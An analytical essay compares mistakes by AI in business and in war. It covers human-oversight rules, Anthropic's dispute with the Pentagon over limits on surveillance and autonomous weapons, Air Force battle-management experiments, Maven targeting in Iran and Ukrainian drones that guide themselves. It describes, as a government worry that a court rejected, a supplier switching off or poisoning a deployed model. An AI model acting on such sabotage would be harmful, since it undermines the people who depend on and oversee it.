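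The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under the Act, most of these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

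Some suppliers are writing similar limits for themselves. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above finishing a task. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its accounts would presumably value that commitment, though the draft is not binding.

Firms can also usually wait to adopt AI. More than three-quarters of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey did not expect to be using it within six months. A late adopter may lose some business, but it can often buy a cheaper and better-tested product.

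### Whether competition pushes firms to drop checks

One objection is that competition puts companies under the same pressure that armed forces face. Paying people to review every decision raises a firm's costs and slows its service compared with rivals that don't. Knight was preparing its code for the day the exchange's new programme opened, and Anthropic's experienced users stop approving each step without any regulator's permission.

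Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, expect AI to shift managers from making decisions towards validating options that machines produce. They also expect speed to tend to take priority over precision. They reach this view by coding themes in 388 documents and using military cases as analogies for firms. Their review shows what experts fear but does not measure how often competition leads a company to remove a check.

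Dropping a check is sometimes sensible, as with Epoch's basic charts. It is most dangerous when the check guards against rare failures, because a firm may profit from carelessness for years. A trading firm that skips protection against a once-in-twenty-years disaster has a 77 per cent chance of avoiding it for five years, with lower costs than its careful rivals.

The objection is therefore partly right. Competition does not make firms careful, and it can weaken checks whose benefits are rare or go to other people. The main remedy is a rule that applies to every competitor or changes what each one gains. Circuit breakers stop all traders at once, and Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a physician.

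## Why a mistake in war costs differently from a mistake in business

A stock exchange can stop all its traders at once, but no common regulator can pause two armies at war. Other conditions that make mistakes bearable in business are also weaker or missing in war. Six questions about an error show most of the differences.

### Six questions about an error

One difference is whether the mistake can be undone. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal later made the airline pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, which roughly covered his loss. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, American forces mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made that mistake, but the deaths would have been just as irreversible if a machine had made it.

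The harm from a mistake in war can fall on people who didn't make it. Air Canada paid for its own chatbot's error. In Ukraine, the government-backed programme Test in Ukraine lets foreign arms makers try out new weapons in combat. Sullivan (2026) points out in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that the makers collect the performance data, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when the weapons fail. Ukraine chose this arrangement and its people also gain if the weapons work, whereas the family in Kabul had no such choice and nothing to gain.

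Opponents try to cause errors in both business and war. Card thieves want a bank's software to make only one kind of error, approving a fraudulent payment. An enemy in war can benefit both when a weapon attacks a false target and when it fails to attack a real one. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, wasting the missiles and protecting the real launchers. An enemy may also want a weapon to hit civilians or allies, as Senator Gallego warned.

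A mistake in war can be harder to discover than one in business. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other side could not find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers. The Pentagon took 19 days to admit that the Kabul strike was a mistake. America's top general had called it "righteous", and the admission came only after journalists had visited the house and interviewed relatives. Reporters can seldom investigate like that during a war.

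A hospital that distrusts a new diagnostic tool can keep its old methods for another year without leaving its patients worse off than before. Ukraine's army has less freedom to wait, because Russia changes its weapons and tactics while Ukraine tests. The head of Brave1, the agency behind Test in Ukraine, advertises that firms there need not "wait months for testing permits". Not every armed force is under that pressure. A navy in peacetime, for example, can spend years on trials.

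A mistake in war can do further damage through the way another country reacts to it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, but the fault went only to computers that received the update. On 7 May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because officials had used poor maps and outdated databases to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military contacts with Washington. The damage depended on whether China's leaders believed the bombing was an accident, and many Chinese people never did.

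### Sullivan's case that military AI is "abnormal"

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, builds a general argument on contrasts like these. He starts from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread gradually, because organisations are cautious, regulators are slow and reorganising work is expensive. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since electricity and the internet both transformed the world. AI has become far more capable since the essay appeared, but the claim about gradual spread still fits the Census Bureau's finding that most American firms do not use AI.

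Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI because it has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan gives three reasons for this exception.

Competition is one reason uncertainty about AI slows its adoption in hospitals and businesses but speeds it up in armies. Patients can sue a doctor who relies on an untested tool, and shareholders can punish an executive who wastes money on one, so doctors and executives have reason to wait. A commander must plan for an enemy who may already have the tool, and even a small gain in speed or precision may decide a fight. Defence officials can also fast-track a purchase, classify it, or send experimental equipment to units that need it urgently.

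Sullivan also argues that armed forces push the costs of failure onto others, since taxpayers cover the loss when a weapons project fails. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Sullivan thinks no business would accept the likely waste. That example is weak, because companies also try several suppliers at once. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the practice as a hedge against depending on one firm.

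Sullivan's point about civilians is stronger. The law tests proportionality one strike at a time. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes, each expected to kill one civilian and each lawful because the target is important enough. If software like Israel's then finds ten times as many equally important targets, the force may lawfully kill 1,000 civilians instead of 100, even if the software makes no mistakes.

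Sullivan's remaining reason is secrecy. Commanders often cannot inspect the place they struck, and analysts tend to see what they expect. He cites military researchers who traced about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Governments can classify the records, invoke state secrets in court and limit their liability, and judges usually defer to them. As a result, a military may keep trusting a tool that fails.

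Sullivan concludes that nobody can simply extend civilian rules to armies, because those rules depend on slow adoption, outside review and firms that bear the consequences of their errors. He wants the law of war to shape a system's design from the start and, before fielding, stronger reviews that can handle secret material. He supports these arguments with cases but does not measure how much faster armies adopt AI than firms do.

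### Why high stakes support opposite conclusions

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also treats AI as unlike earlier inventions. It concludes that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. Sullivan starts from a similar premise but argues for more review. Neither makes an obvious mistake in reasoning, because higher stakes increase the harm from both acting wrongly and acting late.

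Suppose that a check lowers the chance of a wrongful engagement by *a* but, by causing delay, raises the chance of a miss by *b*. If the check costs *c* in wages, and *W* and *M* are again the costs of the two errors, the check is worthwhile when

*aW* > *bM* + *c*.

Suppose each error costs $100, and a $5 check prevents a wrongful action in 2 per cent of cases, but the delay causes a miss in 1 per cent. On average, the check saves $2 per case and costs $6, so a business would drop it. If each error costs a thousand times as much, the check saves $2,000 and costs $1,005, so it is worthwhile. But if the delay causes a miss in 3 per cent of cases, the check does more harm than good however much an error costs, because it causes more errors than it prevents and both kinds cost the same.

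Businesses mostly skip checks because of the wages they cost (*c*), and armies mostly because of the harm that delay does (*b*). When lives are at stake, there is good reason to ignore the wages, but whether to check still depends on how much harm the delay does and on which error is worse.

### Hospitals, airliners, power grids and army offices

Many civilian mistakes also kill people, and many military ones are trivial. The six questions give a mixed picture when applied to typical errors in five settings:

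| | Hospital treatment | Airline flight | Power grid | Army payroll | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be undone? | Often not | Not after a crash | Power returns, but some harm remains | Usually | No |
| Who bears it? | Patients | Passengers and crew | The public | Soldiers | People near the target |
| Does an opponent want it? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Does anyone learn of it? | Often | Nearly always | Yes | Usually | Often not |
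| Can adoption wait? | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Not always |
| Can it spread? | Rarely | To aircraft of the same design | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if someone retaliates |

Aviation is the most instructive civilian case. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight software, acting on false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, nearly all of whom had no say in the design. The case resembles a military one up to that point, but investigators from outside Boeing then recovered the flight recorders and published their findings, and regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States.

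Power grids resemble war more closely, since a local failure in Ohio in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people and hostile hackers have attacked Ukraine's grid. Even without an enemy, mistakes can be kept secret and harm people who had no part in them. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on software that scored people for risk, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The scale of the injustice took years to emerge, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

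These cases suggest that some of what Sullivan calls abnormal comes from how governments organise armed forces and could change. An army could give independent investigators security clearances and let them examine strikes much as they examine crashes, although it would still face an enemy.

Much military work is ordinary office work, so the harm a model's mistakes could do depends more on the task than on whether a soldier uses it. If a chatbot on GenAI.mil misstates the rules on leave, a clerk can correct the mistake as easily as in any company. But if the same chatbot summarises reports about a suspected target, a mistake could kill someone. The AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense* describes a paper by Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues, who argue that commercial models used for intelligence and targeting already pose underappreciated risks to civilians.

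### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

Commercial and military terms conflicted openly when Anthropic negotiated over wider military use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024. The terms for these agencies were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, and the two sides agree on most of it.

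In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could go on GenAI.mil only if the company removed all restrictions and permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of its restrictions but kept two. In January Hegseth's strategy memo made "any lawful use" a required term in the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, he said AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

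Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, had a more practical objection: he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. In combat, such a call could easily take longer than the time available to decide. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

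Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with it. According to Sullivan, American forces reportedly used Claude less than 24 hours later as they began operations in Iran.

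### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage "or otherwise subvert" a system. She read it as applying to covert acts, not to open disagreement over a contract.

The government had also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might poison a later version. Lin found no basis for that fear. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Michael had emailed Amodei a day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that Hegseth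 had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reasoning. This statute's list of threats ends with "otherwise manipulate", and the majority held that a supplier can do that without any bad motive. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who use deception.

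The difference in wording explains only part of the conflict. Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had stayed within it. The two courts also gave different weight to war. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges plainly thought that wrongly restricting the Pentagon would be worse than wrongly harming the company.

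On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the second designation stands. Yet the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring.

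### Why an army may refuse limits that a company accepts

A company that buys software usually accepts the supplier's rules on how to use it. The rules seldom stop it from doing anything urgent, and if they do, it can switch suppliers or sue to recover its losses later. A navy that loses a ship because a supplier's rules kept it from acting can't get the ship back by suing. Another objection to letting suppliers set such rules is democratic, since voters can remove a government that fights badly but not a company that forbids a lawful mission.

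Armed forces nevertheless often accept suppliers' limits. Pilots stay below the temperature at which the manufacturer says an engine will fail. Until November 2024, Ukraine accepted American restrictions on firing long-range missiles into Russia because it had no better supplier. Anthropic's case is unusual because a private company was limiting its own government.

The two limits also deserve different answers. The limit on autonomous weapons was largely a claim about what Claude can do, and the maker of a model knows a good deal about how it fails. The Pentagon could have tested the claim and asked Anthropic to drop the limit once Claude passed. The limit on surveillance concerns what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, which no test can settle. Nguyen asks whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide that, and favours Congress. That seems right,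 since both Anthropic's terms and the executive's reading of "lawful" can change without a public vote. Anthropic partly mixed the two kinds of reason, though, by also saying that dropping the limits would betray the company's founding purpose.

Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The government replied that Claude could still reach government systems through other contractors, though Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules appear to cover subcontractors too. Refusing to buy Claude would have met most of the Pentagon's stated concerns at much less cost to Anthropic.

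It would not have removed the Pentagon's dependence on its suppliers. Anthropic could neither see nor stop the military's use of Claude, so the limits worked only as promises in a contract. A supplier's leverage comes from its control over the next model. A force that wants every new model within 30 days needs its suppliers' goodwill each time, unlike a force content with last year's model. NSPM-11 tries to reduce that leverage by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use, but this works only while other suppliers are willing to replace them.

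### Is the difference one of kind or of degree?

If war differs from business only in degree, armies and companies should have similar habits and error rates on tasks that are alike on the six questions. Researchers could test this by comparing how an army and a large company use AI to schedule vehicle repairs. If the army dropped checks that the company kept, even with no enemy nearby and no rush, that would support Sullivan's view that military institutions themselves weaken the usual restraints.

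To test the effect of secrecy separately, investigators with security clearances could examine a random sample of strikes and count how many of the mistakes the force had already found. If the force had missed most of them, and made fewer mistakes after receiving the investigators' findings, then ordinary feedback works in war too when someone provides it. To test the argument from competition, researchers could compare losses in similar units that received the same tool at different times, which Ukraine's uneven deliveries may allow.

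The most likely difference in kind between a mistake in war and a mistake in business is how other states react. Testers might have measured how often the databases used for the Belgrade strike gave a wrong address, but not how China would respond to the bombing of its embassy. A bank's opponents also react to its decisions, but the bank knows roughly what a stolen payment will cost.

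## Does deciding faster win?

Hegseth's slogan is that speed wins, and the Cipher Brief essay depends on the claim that a difference in speed settles the outcome of some contests. Testing these claims requires separating faster decisions from better decisions, and both from better results in war. A staff can approve strikes in half the time and still choose the wrong targets, or choose the right ones and still lose the war. Good evidence shows that AI makes military decisions faster. The evidence that it makes them better is mixed, and there is very little evidence that it wins wars.

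### The Air Force's experiments in Las Vegas

The most direct tests are a series of two-week US Air Force experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers build software for one part of the job of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares how crews perform with and without the software.

Four companies and a team of military programmers took part in the first sprint, in April 2025, with American and Canadian crews. The task was to work out which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield. Crews first played a scenario with their usual tools, then similar scenarios with the new software, according to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Because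 every crew used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Later sprints took on other parts of the job:

| Sprint | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide what can be done about an object | Baseline | One-seventh of the time, three times as many valid options, similar error rate |
| July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
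| September 2025 | Build a plan of action | About 19 minutes, 48 per cent workable | Under a minute, 97 per cent workable for the best tool |
| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in about the same time, by one captain's account |

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software in the July 2025 sprint was about as accurate as people, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to some 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent.

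Major General Robert Claude (no relation to Anthropic's model), who helped lead the project, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives an example of a subtle error, a plan that sends a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud. Such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the errors because it left no time for checks and balances.

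Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours per problem, so in practice the officer would look at the top few and trust the software's ranking of the rest. If 30 per cent of the solutions are unworkable, the value of having 300 depends almost entirely on whether the software ranks the good ones first.

The September result is the best evidence that software can improve decisions as well as speed them up. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes how six companies and a military team worked with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain on problems that included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting warship. People produced workable plans less than half the time.

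Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained why in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to redo that work whenever the information changed.

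The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical people. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. Evaluators judged the plans without an enemy reacting to them, and organisers added weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks, and members of the Space Force joined the air crews. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes the captain whose team went from one task an hour to five or six, though by then the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley's official account of a later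 sprint, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Maven and the bombing of Iran

The main American tool for speeding up real strikes is the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes image-recognition models that put a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite video. A user can pick one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and send the order from the same screen. Staff used to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, said they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

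Supporters often say that Maven lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. The figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. This is a large saving in staff, but it does not show that the smaller cell decided faster or better, and the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets.

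Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets they reject as well as those they choose. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Palantir claims a larger saving than Probasco's hundredfold. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that finding a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026, according to an opinion article in Rudaw. That would be a 650- to 1,300-fold saving in labour. But Palantir sells the product, and working hours don't measure how many of the targets were right. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the corps's analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

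The campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On 11 March the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put the total above 5,500. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

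Officials have said less about what AI contributed. Cooper said that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decisions, but he named no system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The next day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how Maven identified targets and proposed ways to strike them. Unnamed sources were more specific. They told the Washington Post that Maven, running on Anthropic's Claude, suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

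It is hard to tell how much faster Maven made the campaign. CSIS calls the first day's thousand targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the opening assault nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may measure different things, and neither separates the software's effect from other causes. A force with more aircraft and missiles in range can hit more targets, and planners normally prepare the targets for the first day of a war long before it starts.

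American forces struck an average of about 460 targets a day up to 11 March and about 290 a day over the following 26 days. Rudaw cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day after Palantir added language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI. If the higher figure is roughly right, the force struck a fifth of that number on its opening day and about a fifteenth on an average day. The gap suggests that something other than finding targets was limiting the campaign, although processing a target is not the same as approving it.

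### Where the bottleneck goes

Suppose it takes 60 minutes to find and strike a target, and 40 of those are analysis. If software cuts the analysis to 4 minutes, the whole process takes 24. Even instant analysis would leave the 20 minutes people need to confirm the target, approve the strike and prepare the weapon. The Cipher Brief's argument for removing the person is based on the same kind of limit.

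Suppose a rocket battery works through one target at a time, fires two rockets at each and receives 24 rockets every 12 hours. With the old cycle, it hits one target an hour and runs out just as the next load arrives. With the new cycle, it hits one every 24 minutes, runs out in less than five hours and waits more than seven for the next load. Either way, it hits 12 targets in 12 hours. The new cycle hits them sooner, which helps if they are about to move. For targets that are not, the battery could use the 36 minutes it saves on each one to check it, without hitting fewer targets overall.

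Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn of this problem in *Beyond Targeting*. The 18th Airborne Corps has made its artillery so responsive that units will quickly run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Air strikes are slowed by planning. American planners normally need 72 hours to organise a day's flights, and they lock the target list 36 hours ahead because a late addition forces changes throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten steps that now take 60 of the 72 hours. Scheduling aircraft, for instance, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18.

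They expect data to be the main obstacle. Software might find two available F-35s and two pilots for a mission but have no record of whether the pilots are qualified to fire the required missile, because the squadron keeps that information in its own files. Data about the enemy can also be out of date, as it apparently was when American forces struck a school in Minab, and faster software only delivers the old data sooner.

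Getting permission can also be the bottleneck. Ohlund notes that an air battle manager has no authority to order a cyber attack or an action in space, and can only prepare options for the commander who does. If a strike needs a minister's approval, the minister's availability may affect how long it takes more than the software's speed does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless people's roles in deciding and checking also change.

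Allies can create bottlenecks for each other. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence but use different settings. One fires on the software's recommendation while the other waits for human review. A joint attack that depends on timing can then go wrong even though one team has become faster.

### Ukrainian drones that steer themselves at the end

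AI has probably had its clearest combat success in Ukraine's drones, mostly by guiding them after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link rather than by speeding up decisions. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers it by watching video from its camera. Russian soldiers put jammers in trenches and on vehicles, so the link tends to fail just as the drone reaches its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to the target while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone then tracks the target and steers the rest of the way. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a pilot known as Mex said his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this guidance.

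CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units can then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The report is based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers.

The size of the gain depends on the hit rate used for comparison. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and that only new pilots fell as low as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Compared with most units, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent is less than a threefold improvement. Some of CSIS's interviewees also make the drones. Ukrainian forces often expect a hit only within a "reasonable radius". Bohdan, a pilot whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that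 it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. AI targeting has spread since then, and Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on medium-range ones.

Terminal guidance improves the last step of the decision cycle, acting. The pilot takes as long as before to choose a target, but the attack is more likely to succeed. This is a good argument for letting a machine fly the last kilometre, but it does not show that the machine should choose the target.

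In most of the cases CSIS studied, deciding faster didn't win, and people kept the decision to attack. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the TFL-1. A person chooses the target, but if the link then fails, the TFL-1 continues by itself and the person can't call off the attack.

Some newer systems can also recognise targets. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then recognise military equipment in live video (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and attack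 targets by itself, and Trench Art (2026) describes Hornets autonomously hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. A Hornet that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear how often crews leave that choice to the drone.

### From successful strikes to success in war

Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of Ukraine's recovery in 2026, including 78 square miles that it retook over five days in February. This is evidence of a better result in war, but they describe several causes: longer range, cheaper production, attacks on Russian radar and jammers, and greater autonomy. They also stress that Ukraine fields new systems faster than Russia can counter them, which supports fast adoption rather than fast decisions.

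Russia has also adapted to jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, whose signal jammers can't block. The cable limits how far the drone can fly, but the pilot can keep control until impact, so this method doesn't require giving the drone more authority. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes how Russia combined these drones with glide bombs and long-range drones to attack Ukrainian supply lines, and concludes that the campaign probably helped Russia advance near Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole.

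Success on the battlefield does not necessarily end a war either. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Ukraine's gains have made a settlement more likely while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate. Ten days into the war with Iran, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. The bombing very likely contributed, though Iran may also have been saving its remaining weapons, and the figures don't show how much AI added. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", but American forces hit about 7,500 more targets in the next four weeks.

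That number is a poor measure of progress. Klare writes that Maven can read damage reports after a strike and produce a new list of targets within minutes. A force with such a tool may never run out of targets, whether or not hitting them brings the war closer to an end.

### What would settle the question

Neither the number of fast decisions nor decision effectiveness accounts for how bad each kind of error is. Suppose there are 100 chances to strike. People judge 90 per cent of cases correctly but act in time in only half, so they make 45 correct strikes and 5 wrongful ones. Software always acts in time but judges only 70 per cent of cases correctly, so it makes 70 correct strikes and 30 wrongful ones. The software has higher decision effectiveness, but it makes 25 more wrongful strikes as well as 25 more correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrongful strike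 is compared with a missed one.

A good experiment would randomly assign crews of similar experience to four groups. The first would work without software, the second would act as soon as the software made a recommendation, and the third would use the same software but spend the time saved on checking. In the fourth, the software would act alone within set limits. All four would face a live opposing team that could jam, move and plant decoys. Researchers would count wrongful engagements, misses and late decisions, and record which side achieved its mission. They should also limit ammunition so that a crew can't look better by firing more. Ohlund says future DASH experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would help, but crews also need a live opponent. Kreps warns that exercises without that pressure can overstate how ready a tool is for war.

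Evidence from real wars will be harder to get. Sullivan says armed forces face institutional and political pressure to describe their operations as successful. Kreps wants every AI recommendation to carry a record of the time, the model version and the supporting evidence, which would let investigators reconstruct what happened. Commanders would also have to say beforehand what result they expect from a faster tool, such as fewer missiles fired at their bases or fewer aircraft lost. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force special operations. Testing that claim would require estimating how many aircraft similar units lost without the tool.

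According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not set concrete goals for its wider plan to connect the military services' sensors and weapons, or tracked the plan's progress.

The most useful comparison in the experiment would be between the two groups that use the same software. If the crews that stopped to check won as often as those that acted at once, and hit fewer wrong targets, commanders would have little reason to skip the check except when they have as little time to decide as the Gravely's crew had. If the crews that checked lost more often because their targets escaped or struck first, the experiment would provide the missing evidence for putting speed first.

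## Does a person who approves a machine's choice control it?

During the war with Iran, Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026). Deptula, the retired general who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, makes a similar distinction in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction is clear when an officer studies a recommendation for an hour, but much less clear when the officer clicks "approve" after ten seconds. All three views of how much to hand over depend on what the officer's approval adds. If it adds nothing, commanders can drop it without any loss, and a law requiring it doesn't protect anyone.

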